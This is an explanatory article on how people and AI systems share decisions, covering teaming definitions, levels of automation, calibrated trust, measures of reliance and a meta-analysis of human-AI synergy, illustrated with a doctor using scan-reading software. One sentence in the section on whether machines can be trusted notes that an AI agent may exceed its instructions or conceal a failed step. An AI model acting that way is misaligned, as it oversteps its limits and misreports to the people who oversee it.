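# How People and AI Make Decisions Together: Trust, Moral Judgment and the Quality of Shared Decisions

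## What does it mean for a person and a machine to decide together?

Human-machine teaming is the study of people and machines that work on the same task and share its decisions. The field draws on psychology, robotics and computer science, and its researchers have worked on aviation, military operations, disaster response and medicine. The machines are now mostly artificial intelligence (AI) systems, software that has learned from data to classify, predict, recommend or, more recently, hold a conversation. A decision is shared when both the person's judgment and the machine's output can change the outcome. This excludes decisions made by a thermostat that nobody touches or by a doctor who has switched the software off.

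Researchers use several overlapping names for the subject. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) ranks them by how closely the person and the machine work together and how much the machine does unaided. In human-machine interaction, the lowest rank, a person makes the decisions and uses the machine through an interface. Human-machine collaboration adds a shared goal. Human-machine teaming means a close partnership, usually with a machine of low or moderate autonomy, and human-autonomy teaming means the same partnership with a machine that acts independently. These distinctions are matters of judgment, and other authors draw them differently.

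### What separates a team from a person with a tool

A human-machine team consists of one or more people and one or more AI systems that depend on each other to complete a shared task. Mutual dependence is the key part of this definition, and the most careful account of it comes from robotics. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) defines capacity as all the knowledge, skills, abilities and resources that someone needs to do a job competently alone. Anyone who lacks part of that capacity is dependent. Interdependence is the set of complementary relationships through which the parties manage their dependencies in a joint activity.

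Their example is a blind person with a guide dog. The dog makes up for the person's lack of sight, but it also creates a new need, since the person must now control where the dog goes. Similarly, a doctor who starts using a program that reads scans must also work out when to believe it.

Johnson and colleagues also separated hard dependencies, which must be met for the job to go ahead, from soft ones, which are opportunities to do it better. A colleague who says "watch your step" is helping with a soft dependency. The distinction matters for medicine because a trained radiologist's dependence on software is soft. She can read a scan without it, but a second reading may catch what she misses.

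*What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) describes human-AI teams with terms from the psychology of all-human teams. Roles are functional when the members cannot swap jobs and divisional when each member could do every part. One member may lead, members may take turns leading, or several may lead at once. The work may be pooled (members contribute without interacting), sequential (one acts, then the next), reciprocal (two members go back and forth) or intensive (everyone works as a unit).

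A machine has to meet further demands if people are to work with it in this way. Johnson and colleagues compared playing a solo with playing a duet, an example they took from the linguist Herbert Clark. The notes may be identical, yet the duet player has extra work, because she has to follow her partner and let her partner follow her. They reduced the extra work to three requirements:

- **Observability.** Each party makes the relevant parts of its status, and of what it knows about the task, visible to the other. A scan reader would show which region triggered its warning and whether the image was too blurred to judge.
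- **Predictability.** Each party acts regularly enough that the other can plan around it. A doctor who knows that the software misses very small nodules will look for those herself. An update that quietly changes what the software misses destroys that knowledge.
- **Directability.** Each party can influence what the other does. The doctor can tell the software to compare today's image with last year's, and a warning from the software can send the doctor back to a corner of the image she had passed over.

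Each requirement applies to both the person and the machine. Johnson and colleagues wanted designers to provide only as much of each as the work needs, since too much information can do as much harm as too little. The list condenses earlier work, above all *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (2004) by Klein, Woods and colleagues.

### Four ways to share one decision

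Suppose a patient's chest scan shows a small shadow on the lung. Someone has to decide whether the patient needs a biopsy, the removal of a piece of tissue for testing. The hospital has software that can read the scan, and the hospital can combine the software with a doctor in four basic ways.

*Advice.* The software marks the shadow and gives a probability of cancer, and the doctor decides, using the software's output as advice. People can form their own judgment before or after seeing the advice. In one experiment that Hughes and Habli reviewed, people estimated the price of a house, then saw the AI's estimate and adjusted their own. In another, people saw the AI's label for a picture and then decided whether to accept it.

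*Veto.* The software classifies the shadow as harmless and files the report unless the doctor objects in time. The doctor and the software may be as good as they were under advice, but if a tired doctor does nothing, the software's answer is now filed, whereas under advice no report would be filed until she decided.

In *division*, the software alone reads the scans on which it is most reliable, perhaps the plainly normal ones, and the doctor alone reads the rest. Researchers use the term "deferral" for a rule that sends each case to one or the other. No patient gets both readers, so the doctor and the software share the work only across the whole set of scans, and much depends on who wrote the rule.

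In a discussion, the doctor and the software can each change their answer before she makes the final decision. She might say that the shadow looks like an old scar, and the software might reply that it has grown since last year's scan. She might then ask to see the two images side by side. This arrangement depends most on the three requirements, and it was hardly practical before software could handle ordinary language.

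Real hospitals can mix the four, for instance by dividing off the normal scans and using advice for the remainder.

### From symbiosis to agents

The idea of people and machines deciding together is older than the technology for it. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist and computing pioneer Licklider (1960) compared the partnership to that of the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, which depend on each other to reproduce and feed. He distinguished it from two kinds of system that already existed. In "mechanically extended man", the machine only extends a person's reach or sharpens their sight. In largely automated systems, people do whatever engineers could not automate. Licklider wanted a computer to think with "in the same way that you think with a colleague".

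Licklider kept a rough log of his own working hours and found that he spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time searching, calculating and plotting graphs to get into a position to think. So he gave the computer the routine work and kept goals, hypotheses and evaluation for people. He also expected computers to do some diagnosis and pattern-matching, though with "a clearly secondary status". Reading scans is diagnosis by pattern-matching, so it is among the jobs he thought least suited to the machine. He conceded that machines would probably outdo the human brain in most functions one day. He estimated that the partnership would last 15 years before then, but said the 15 "may be 10 or 500".

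In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up a scale of ten levels of automation to describe how much a machine does. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) made the scale widely known in their paper *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. At the first level the person does everything, and at the second the computer offers a full set of options. Further up, the computer recommends one option, then carries it out if the person approves, then allows only a limited time for a veto. At the top it acts without consulting anyone. Advice and veto each have an obvious place on this scale. Division is harder to place because each scan sits at one end or the other, and so is discussion because the scale doesn't measure going back and forth. The 2000 paper also splits a task into four stages, which are gathering information, analysing it, choosing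 and acting. A hospital might automate the analysis of a scan almost fully and the choice of treatment not at all.

The computer scientist Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, called the one-dimensional scale "mind-limiting" because it implies that more automation always means less human control. He put automation and human control on separate axes. A surgical robot, for example, is highly automated and gives the surgeon finer control of the incision than a bare hand would. Sheridan had remarked in 2000 that people took the published levels more seriously than he and his colleagues expected.

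AI agents, systems that carry out a chain of steps towards a goal with little supervision, are even harder to place on the scale. An agent that compared the scans, ordered a follow-up, booked the appointment and drafted the letter to the patient would make many small decisions between the doctor's checks. She might rarely use her veto, even if she had one over every decision.

### How loosely researchers use the word "team"

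Interest in agents has made the definition more urgent, and Hughes and Habli checked how consistently the field had used one. They searched three databases for papers up to April 2025 with "human-AI team" in the title or keywords, and found 53 papers reporting 54 experiments. They coded each experiment by how members depended on one another's work, whether roles were interchangeable, who led and how communication flowed. Five combinations of these features appeared at least three times.

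| Type | Members | How the work connects | Roles | Who leads | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistant | One person, one AI | In sequence | Fixed | One member | 18 |
| Ad hoc dependency | Three or more | All together | Fixed | Shared | 11 |
| Ad hoc forced dependency | One person, one AI | Back and forth | Fixed | One member | 6 |
| Paired equanimity | One person, one AI | Back and forth | Interchangeable | Shared | 4 |
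| Group equanimity | Three or more | All together | Interchangeable | Shared | 3 |

Some of the types are similar. Group equanimity differs from ad hoc dependency only in that the members could swap roles. But the AI assistant and paired equanimity share almost nothing except that one person works with one AI. In an AI-assistant study, a person might label pictures of dogs with a program's help. In a paired-equanimity study, a person and an AI might play football with cars in the video game *Rocket League*, each free to take the ball. Findings about sharing leadership in the game are unlikely to help a doctor who always makes the final decision, and Hughes and Habli doubted that findings carry over between types in general. None of the experiments used pooled work, which includes the purest form of division, where doctor and software never see each other's scans. This research therefore offers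 little guidance to a hospital considering that arrangement.

Berretta and colleagues proposed a strict definition in 2023, under which the members of a human-AI team must have "unique and complementary capabilities", depend on each other, act as team members and meet several other conditions. Hughes and Habli calculated that requiring unique capabilities and an AI that people perceive as a teammate would exclude 25 of the 54 studies. These are the 18 AI-assistant studies, in which the AI is hard to tell from a tool, and the seven in which the person and the machine have the same role.

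The exact counts are somewhat uncertain, because one author did the coding with a scheme built for teams of people, and the search missed papers that use the terms "human-autonomy" or "human-agent" teams. But those faults can't explain a gap as wide as the one between a program that labels dogs and a partner in *Rocket League*. A further problem is that the strict reading excludes the AI assistant, such as the program that advises a doctor, even though this is probably the form of shared decision that most people will encounter. The broader definition includes it because it requires only soft dependence.

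### Teammate or tool?

Some researchers think that no machine belongs in a team. Shneiderman named Johnson and colleagues as opponents and wrote that computers "are not teammates, collaborators, or co-active partners". His first main reason was that designers who imitate a human partner neglect what computers do better than people, such as running sophisticated algorithms over large amounts of sensor data. His second was that talk of partnership blurs responsibility, which he thought should stay with the people who operate the machine. He observed that users of lifts and cameras appreciate a great deal of automation and still think of themselves as operating the device.

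*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026) traced the disagreement over whether AI is a teammate or a tool to the 1960s. It attributed the teammate view to Licklider and the tool view to the engineer Douglas Engelbart, who wanted to augment human intellect with better instruments. This history is slightly oversimplified, because Tong described Licklider's partnership as co-equal, whereas Licklider had people set the goals and judge the computer's contributions.

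The argument for treating the machine as a teammate is mostly about design. Johnson and colleagues objected to the usual engineering practice of dividing a task into pieces and assigning each one to the person or the machine. In close cooperation, some steps belong to both, and a designer who thinks only of separate pieces will not build the signals and controls that those steps need. This argument does not require the machine to have intentions or loyalties.

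Shneiderman's own examples fit their argument fairly well. One is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose automatic flight-control system contributed to two fatal crashes. By his account, the user manual did not describe the system, and Boeing had not trained pilots to override it. This was excessive automation, but it was also a machine that pilots could not observe, predict or direct. For the scan reader, both camps would want each warning to have a visible basis and be easy to overrule.

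Researchers still disagree about whether influence should run both ways. Johnson and colleagues allowed the machine to direct the person, and to perceive or decide for her, wherever that helps the joint task. Shneiderman wanted people in charge except in special cases such as airbags and pacemakers, where a person has no time to act and the computer should have full control. He offered no experiment showing that designers build safer systems when they drop the word "teammate", and the metaphor's effect on design is still an open empirical question. Hughes and Habli noted that with enough goodwill one could find interdependence in a calculator, and they asked whether a framework made for human teams is helpful at all for people working with machines.

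### Three questions for any shared decision

A hospital can judge a decision that its doctors and software made together without first settling that dispute. It can ask three questions about any such decision, including the one about the lung shadow.

Judging whether the decision was accurate means comparing the doctor and the software together with each alone. The combination is not necessarily more accurate, and Tong reported that on judgment tasks it tends to do worse than the AI alone.

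One way to judge a shared decision is to ask whether it was morally defensible. A correct reading of a medical image does not settle what to do next. A frail patient may prefer to leave a probable cancer alone. A cut-off that spares most patients a needless biopsy may miss more tumours in one group than in another, and whether that is acceptable depends on what people owe each other as well as on error rates.

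Who answers for a mistake depends on how the decision was shared. Suppose that the shadow was cancer and the report called it harmless. Under advice, a doctor made the decision and can explain it. Under veto, she failed to object, perhaps to one report among hundreds. Under division, no doctor saw the scan, and the patient would have to seek an answer from whoever wrote the rule, bought the software or built it.

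## What is trust in a machine, and how is it measured?

A doctor using advice from software must judge how much to trust it, usually without knowing in detail how it works. Psychologists had studied trust between people for decades before engineers began studying trust in machines, and the engineers borrowed much of the psychologists' vocabulary.

### A definition that began with managers and employees

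Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, asked why employees trust some colleagues and not others. They defined trust as the willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, expecting that party to do something important, whether or not one can monitor or control it. Predictability alone is not enough for trust. If a manager always punishes people who bring bad news, employees can predict his reaction, but they won't trust him with bad news.

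They reduced a long list of reasons for trusting someone to three. Ability is skill in a particular domain. Benevolence is wanting to do good for the person who trusts, apart from any profit. Integrity is following principles that the person finds acceptable. For example, a junior employee choosing a mentor may hesitate to tell one candidate about his mistakes because she has no attachment to him, even though she is skilled and honest. Another candidate means well but knows little about the company, and her help could damage his career.

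Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) adapted this work to machines and defined trust as a person's attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help achieve the person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. They called trust an attitude, rather than a willingness, because they wanted to separate belief, attitude, intention and action. A doctor believes that the software has been right about recent scans, feels that she can count on it, intends to use it today, and follows its answer. Even if she trusts the software, a heavy workload or confidence in her own eye can keep her from using it. A researcher who defined trust as the action itself could not distinguish these influences from trust.

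Lee and See also adapted the three reasons for trust to machines. Ability became *performance*, meaning what the machine does and how reliably. Integrity became *process*, meaning how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. Benevolence became *purpose*, meaning why its designers built it and whether people are using it for that. For a scan reader, performance is the number of tumours it finds. Process is whether it responds to the lung tissue or to an irrelevant mark on the image. Purpose includes whether its designers meant it for screening healthy adults or for patients who already have symptoms.

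### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trustworthiness is how far the machine deserves trust, and reliance is the behaviour of following its advice or leaving the decision to it. These can come apart completely:

- **Trustworthiness alone.** Some paper-mill operators in the 1980s rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. The machines' capabilities did not depend on the operators' opinion of them.
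- **Trust alone.** A doctor may admire a scan reader that is in fact poor, and never follow it because her hospital has not bought it.
- **Reliance alone.** A clinic that has lost its only radiologist may follow a poor program that its staff distrust, since they have nobody else to ask.

Reliance without trust is common outside such extreme cases. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), an interview study, students trusted human experts more than AI but turned to AI more often. They called it "terrible at math" but said it was their only option at two in the morning. They placed more trust in sources they thought knew more, while they relied more on sources that were easier to approach. If that is right, persuading students that their teachers are experts will not lead more of them to ask their teachers for help.

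Engineers sometimes blur the distinction between trust and trustworthiness. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021) found that American defence research concentrated on building trust "into the system" through features such as transparency and reliability. Those features can make a machine more trustworthy, but a soldier who doesn't notice them, or who had a bad experience with the previous model, may still not trust it.

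### Calibrated trust

Trust is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the machine's capabilities, and it can lead to automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence. In Lee and See's example, the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Distrust is trust that falls short of the machine's capabilities, and it leaves useful help unused.

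However, a single level of trust can be right overall and still wrong for particular tasks. Suppose that software for reading scans is right about 98 per cent of large shadows and 70 per cent of small ones, and that large shadows are common enough to make it right 90 per cent of the time overall. A doctor who trusts it "about 90 per cent" on every scan is well calibrated on average, but she trusts it slightly too little on large shadows and far too much on small ones. Lee and See used the term *functional specificity* for trust that distinguishes between the parts of a machine's job, and *temporal specificity* for trust that follows changes over time, such as a drop in accuracy after the hospital buys a new scanner. They defined *resolution* as how much trust changes when capability changes. If the doctor knows that the software is worse on small shadows but lowers her trust only from 92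 to 88 per cent, her resolution is poor.

### How trust grows, breaks and recovers

People have some trust in a machine before they use it, based on their general tendency to trust, its reputation and what they have heard about its purpose. Between people, trust often starts with predictability and may grow into something like faith. Lee and See reported that this order can reverse with machines. Operators who had read what an automatic controller was for began with faith in it and judged its predictability only later. Lee and See concluded that trust has no fixed stages and depends on the information people have.

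Experience then corrects the first impression, at least when feedback is quick. In *Shoulda, Coulda, Woulda*, Dreslin and Baweja described a 2019 experiment in which 30 people inspected drinking glasses with the help of a program whose accuracy the researchers set between 30 and 90 per cent. Participants' trust started below the program's accuracy and moved close to it after repeated use, though they eventually trusted the program more than its accuracy justified. A doctor learns more slowly, because she may wait months to find out whether a shadow on a scan was cancer.

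Errors reduce trust in a machine, and false alarms seem to reduce overall trust more than misses do. One likely reason is that a false alarm is obvious once someone checks it, whereas a miss may go unnoticed. Dreslin and Baweja suggested that people forgive a colleague more readily than a machine because they expect the machine to always be right and because a colleague can show an intention to improve. Their review included only three studies, so this explanation is tentative.

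Trust is harder to recover because people usually stop using a machine they distrust, and then have no way of seeing that it has improved. Lee and Moray found in 1992 that operators' trust did not fully recover after an automated system became reliable again. One possible reason is that an operator who has taken over a pump by hand can no longer watch the automatic controller run it. When software only advises a doctor, she still sees the marks she ignores and may notice that they have become better. If the scans are divided between her and the software, she would not see the ones it reads and would have to rely on someone else to tell her that it had improved.

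There is little evidence on how to repair trust in language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. Dreslin and Baweja used comments from a laboratory survey that compared three remedies after a model's mistakes: confidence scores, transparency, and a chance to rate and comment on each answer. They analysed only the group that could comment, so their results cannot show which remedy works best. Of the 16 people in that group, eight left comments. These eight caught the one answer that the researchers had deliberately made wrong, but they also lost trust over padded answers, clumsy wording and facts they could not check. One was reluctant to believe an answer about Jupiter because they didn't know the planet's moons. Trust therefore depended on what people already knew as well as on whether the model was right.

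People tend to believe plausible explanations without examining them, so explaining an answer may not correct misplaced trust. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) therefore proposed showing explanations when a user's trust is low, hypothesizing that this would reduce underreliance without an equal rise in overreliance. That is a better aim than simply restoring trust, because users should not regain trust in a machine that still makes the same mistakes.

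### Asking people how much they trust

Most studies of trust use questionnaires, and a standard one is the 12-item Trust in Automation Scale. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of measures for generative AI, reports that McGrath and colleagues validated the scale for current AI systems in 2025 and derived a three-item version. Scores on both versions changed when the researchers changed how trustworthy the system was, and the short version predicted people's intention to rely on it. These results support the scales as measures of attitude, but people may not follow advice even when they intend to.

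Some questionnaires keep the three reasons for trusting a person, which are expertise, integrity and benevolence. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) reproduces one written for an adviser who plans a student's courses, with items on how competent, sincere and selfish the adviser was. The competence item would work well enough for an AI that reads medical scans. But a doctor asked whether that AI was selfish might think of the company that sells it, or might pick the middle of the scale.

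The larger problem is that questionnaire answers only weakly predict behaviour. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment in which people checked factual claims with an AI system's help, those who trusted the system more followed its verdicts more often. The correlation was 0.425, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, so differences in trust accounted for about 18 per cent (0.425 squared) of the differences in how often people followed the advice. People who trusted the system more also used the underlying evidence less (a correlation of −0.29). One participant explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports the same figures but calls the measure "subjective reliance" instead of trust, so a reader looking for studies of reliance could mistake a questionnaire score for a measure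 of behaviour.

Older research on automation suggests the same. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that had measured both trust and dependence and found that the correlation between them across people was on average "quite low". Lee and See had already collected cases in which people's attitudes and behaviour did not match. People said they preferred automated aids to human ones, yet they were more likely to neglect the automated aids. In a 1993 experiment, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4 per cent of the automation's failures, and the others detected 18.7 per cent.

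Some of this weakness is to be expected, because a questionnaire covers the system as a whole while reliance happens scan by scan, and time pressure or a hospital rule can determine whether doctors rely on the system, whatever they feel about it. Questionnaires are still useful for finding out whether people will adopt a tool, or why they resent one they have to use. *Beyond AI Literacy* also describes a 2025 scale on which people report how they use generative AI to solve problems, with separate scores for reflective, cautious, thoughtless and collaborative use. These scores are closer to behaviour than a trust score is, although people who rely on AI thoughtlessly may not report it accurately.

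### Weight on advice

Researchers who want to observe reliance directly usually have a person give an answer, show the person some advice and then ask for a final answer. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces this set-up to earlier work on human advice, in which a "judge" hears from an "advisor". When the answers are numbers, researchers calculate the weight on advice:

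weight on advice = (final answer − initial answer) / (advice − initial answer)

Suppose a doctor puts the probability of cancer at 40 per cent, the software puts it at 60, and she settles on 55. The weight she gave its advice is (55 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.75, so she moved three quarters of the way to the software's estimate. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 would mean she adopted it.

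The formula does not account for who was right. If the best estimate was 60, her error shrank from 20 points to 5. If it was 42, her error grew from 2 points to 13, but the weight is still 0.75. Averages can also mislead, because a weight of 0.5 could mean that ten doctors each went halfway, or that five adopted the advice and five ignored it. The formula also gives no value when the doctor and the software start with the same number, although agreement may well make her more confident.

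When answers are not numbers, researchers usually use the switch fraction instead, which is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the machine's answer. It also doesn't account for whether the machine was right.

### Two rates of appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means following the machine when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. The simplest way to measure it is to compare the final answer with the advice and ignore what the person thought at first. Schemmer and colleagues objected in 2023 that this cannot separate good judgment from coincidence, and they proposed two rates:

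- **Relative AI reliance** is the share of the person's errors that correct advice repairs. The calculation takes every case in which the person was wrong at first and the advice was right, and counts how often the final answer was right.
- **Relative self-reliance** is the share of the person's correct answers that survive wrong advice. It takes every case in which the person was right at first and the advice was wrong, and counts how often the person stayed right.

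Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, set out the eight possible patterns for a single decision. The table adapts theirs.

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Simple comparison | Two rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Not counted |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate | Not counted |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | AI reliance: failure |
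| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate | AI reliance: success |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Self-reliance: failure |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate | Self-reliance: success |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | Not counted |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate | Not counted |

The difference matters because, as the last row shows, a doctor who never looked at the software's answer would still get credit for appropriate reliance on every scan that was easy for both.

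Suppose she reads 100 scans. She and the software are both right at first on 80 and both wrong on 5, and none of these answers changes. On 10 scans she is wrong and the software is right, and she accepts its correction 6 times. On the other 5 she is right and the software is wrong, and she keeps her answer 3 times. The simple comparison gives 89 per cent appropriate reliance. Both proposed rates are 60 per cent, because she chose correctly on only 9 of the 15 scans where she and the software first disagreed.

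Separating cases where the advice was right from cases where it was wrong can change how a result is interpreted. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice in 40.0 per cent of cases without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that could easily be chance. Explanations did not measurably improve people's ability to tell good advice from bad. The review *Explain To Decide* (2023) reports a similar pattern in an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, where explanations affected relative AI reliance but had no significant effect on relative self-reliance.

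Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance objectively, and ten used relative AI reliance. The two rates require the person to answer before seeing the advice, which many real systems do not, and they leave out cases in which both the person and the AI were wrong. They may also rest on few cases. In the example above, if the person had kept one more correct reading despite wrong advice, relative self-reliance would have risen from 60 to 80 per cent. The evidence behind the rates is also narrow, since 20 of the 22 experiments recruited novices and seven used a simulated AI.

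Both rates also require someone to know the right answer. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) points out that personal and moral questions may have no single correct answer, and then neither rate can be calculated. AI agents cause a different problem. A doctor who asks an agent to arrange a patient's follow-up has no first answer of her own for most of the steps, so there is nothing to compare. Raees and Papangelis noted that most studies score each interaction separately and that few follow reliance over time, as a measure for agents would probably have to do.

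### When the machine judges the person

A machine that works with people may also need to estimate when to rely on them. In *Artificial Trust in Mutually Adaptive Human-Machine Teams*, Centeio Jorge, de Visser and colleagues (2024) used "artificial trust" to mean a machine's belief about how trustworthy a teammate is for a given task. They did not claim that it is the same as human trust. Artificial trust combines estimates of the teammate's competence (can they do the task?) and willingness (will they do it?). People may avoid a task because it is tedious or far away, and a robot that predicted this could do the task itself.

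They planned to test the idea in a simulated search and rescue mission, in which one person and one robot free injured victims. One version of the robot would allocate tasks without using the person's preferences, another would use them, and a third would use them and also present its plan before the first mission. Participants could change the allocation before the second mission.

There is no ground truth for checking a machine's estimate of how trustworthy a person is, because nobody can observe trustworthiness directly. The best available test is whether the team performs better and the person is satisfied. A designer also has to choose a threshold below which the machine stops relying on the person, and to decide whether the machine should aim for speed, low risk or a satisfied teammate.

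Centeio Jorge (2026), in *Modelling Artificial Trust for Effective Human-AI Teamwork*, reported that people wanted artificial teammates to consider their preferences only in non-critical situations. In urgent work they cared most about efficiency. She also warned that giving machines the power to distrust people could harm individuals or undermine their autonomy. In a hospital, for example, a rule for dividing up scans could rate a doctor too low and send her fewer difficult cases. She would then have fewer chances to show that the rating was wrong, just as a doctor who distrusts software has fewer chances to find out that it is reliable.

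### Can anyone trust a machine at all?

Some philosophers think this research is misnamed, because machines can be relied on but not trusted. In 1986 Annette Baier illustrated the difference with Immanuel Kant, whose neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them. On this view, trust can be betrayed, and a machine that misses a tumour on a scan betrays no one. Some of the field's own sources support the objection. Mayer and colleagues limited their definition of trust to parties that people perceive as acting with volition, and Dreslin and Baweja held that computers have neither benevolence nor integrity, which leaves only ability and predictability to judge.

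Lee and See acknowledged that machines lack intentions but argued that a machine embodies its designers' intentions, so a question about its purpose has a real answer. They added that people attribute motives to machines anyway, especially to machines that speak. The weakness of the first argument is that it seems to move the trust from the software to the company that made it, which someone who holds the philosophers' view can accept.

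Lee and See described an experiment from 2000 in which participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could hand over control of a pump. Some believed they were handing it to another operator and others to an automatic controller, but the same program took over in both cases. Trust fell quickly in both groups when the pump performed badly. Participants' willingness to delegate to the supposed operator also depended on how trustworthy they thought they themselves appeared, but this made no difference with the controller. People seem to have an attitude towards machines that is much like trust, but without the mutual regard that is part of trusting a person.

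Much of the dispute is therefore about which attitude should be called trust. *A Survey of AI Reliance* (2024) notes that theoretical work on the subject takes its distinctions from philosophy, which can leave researchers torn between the theory and their colleagues' practice. Lee and See's definition requires only uncertainty, vulnerability and an agent that can help or fail to help, and a doctor using scan-reading software meets all of these conditions. The philosophers have a stronger case about blame, since a doctor who feels betrayed by software has nobody to be angry with except the people who built it, sold it or told her to use it.

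The distinction is harder to draw for AI agents. A system that reads scans can only be accurate or inaccurate, but an agent that orders tests and writes to patients can also exceed its instructions or conceal a failed step. Such behavior involves the agent's conduct as well as its skill, so the older category of integrity covers it better than performance does, even if nobody supposes that the agent has a conscience.

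## Do people decide better with an AI than either would alone?

Measures of reliance score each choice a doctor makes to follow or overrule her software. Researchers can also ask whether she and the software get more scans right together. The answer depends on the baseline, the performance they compare the pair with.

Suppose a doctor reads 80 of 100 scans correctly on her own, the software reads 90 correctly on its own, and the doctor reads 86 correctly with the software's advice. Her improvement of 6 scans is called augmentation, which means that a person does better with the AI than alone. There was no synergy, which requires the pair to beat both the person alone and the AI alone, because the software would have read 4 more scans correctly without the doctor. It would be accurate to describe this result either as AI improving diagnosis or as doctors making AI worse.

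Many studies compare people working with AI only to people working alone, and not to the AI alone. Of the 140 reports in the review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, 121 had positive results for people working with AI. The outcomes ranged from accuracy to whether staff accepted the system, and the reviewers warned against treating the count as an estimate of effectiveness. *Digitally Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Traditional Chinese Medicine*, a small study, made both comparisons. On five clinical cases, physicians alone scored 28.97 for quality on average, physicians with an AI's help scored 33.62, and the AI alone scored 33.80. The AI helped the physicians a great deal, but their scores with its help were not detectably better than the AI's own. With only five answers from the AI alone, the study could easily have missed a modest difference.

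Each baseline has its use. If the law requires a doctor to sign every report, the hospital can't use the software alone, and augmentation shows whether the software was worth buying. A hospital that is allowed to use the software without a doctor also needs to know how well the software does by itself.

### What 106 experiments found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) made both comparisons in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 106 experiments. They included only experiments that had measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. Their search of three databases for work from January 2020 to June 2023 produced 5,126 papers, of which 74 qualified. The experiments yielded 370 effect sizes, because one experiment can test several versions of a system or measure performance in several ways.

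They put accuracy, error and quality on one scale using Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' averages in units of their standard deviation, corrected for small samples. If people's accuracy on a task has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a g of 0.5 means a difference of 5 points. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), which is called augmentation. But they did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.23, −0.39 to −0.07), so there was no synergy on average.

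The combination also beat the AI alone by 0.30, although that difference could be due to chance (−0.03 to 0.62). A combination can beat people on average, and perhaps the AI on average, yet still lose to the better of the two because the better partner changes from task to task. Suppose a person scores 60 and an AI 90 on one task, they swap scores on another, and the combination scores 80 on both. The combination's average is then 5 points higher than either partner's, but on each task it scores 10 points below the better partner.

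The results also varied with the kind of task and with who was better at it:

| Experiments | Effect sizes | Synergy (g) | 95 per cent interval | Augmentation (g) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 | 0.64 |
| Decision tasks | 336 | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 | 0.65 |
| Creation tasks | 34 | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Person better alone | 121 | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.65 | 0.40 |
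| AI better alone | 249 | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 | 0.74 |

### Deciding and creating

In a decision task, participants chose from a set of options or gave a number. In a creation task, they produced something open-ended, such as text or an image. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant (p = 0.006), but the gain in creation tasks was not.

Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesized that the difference between creation and decision tasks arises because creative work divides naturally into parts. Making a good picture, for example, takes an idea, which a person may supply, and a lot of routine filling-in, which an AI can do as well or better. In most of the decision tasks, however, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and then the person chose between the two answers.

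Results also varied by type of decision. The losses came from yes-or-no decisions (g = −0.53) and numerical estimates (−0.81), while choices among several categories showed a small gain that could easily be due to chance (0.11). The average for "decisions" may therefore mislead a hospital, because judging whether a shadow on a scan is cancer is a yes-or-no decision, while identifying which of six diseases a patient has is a choice among categories. The groups may also differ in ways other than the form of the answer, such as how good the AI was.

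Only three experiments gave the person and the AI separate parts of the work in advance:

- Physical therapists reviewed an analysis of a patient and gave the AI feedback on its features, and the AI then produced the assessment. It was right 93 per cent of the time, against 75 per cent for the therapists alone and 87 per cent for the AI alone.
- An AI learned to classify images and also to predict how a person would classify them. It kept the images on which it was more confident than it expected the person to be, and passed on the rest. This is deferral, and it reached 84 per cent, against 67 for people and 75 for the AI.
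- An AI drafted a summary of an online post and a person edited it. The edited summaries scored 5.5 out of 7, better than the AI's own (4.7) but worse than those that people wrote from scratch (5.8).

Pooled, these three experiments gave a synergy of 0.22, but with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87 that figure is close to uninformative.

### Hotel reviews and birds

The results differed most between tasks on which people alone outperformed the AI and tasks on which the AI alone outperformed people. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrated this with an experiment that Cabrera and colleagues published in 2023, which kept the interface, participant pool and AI accuracy the same across different tasks.

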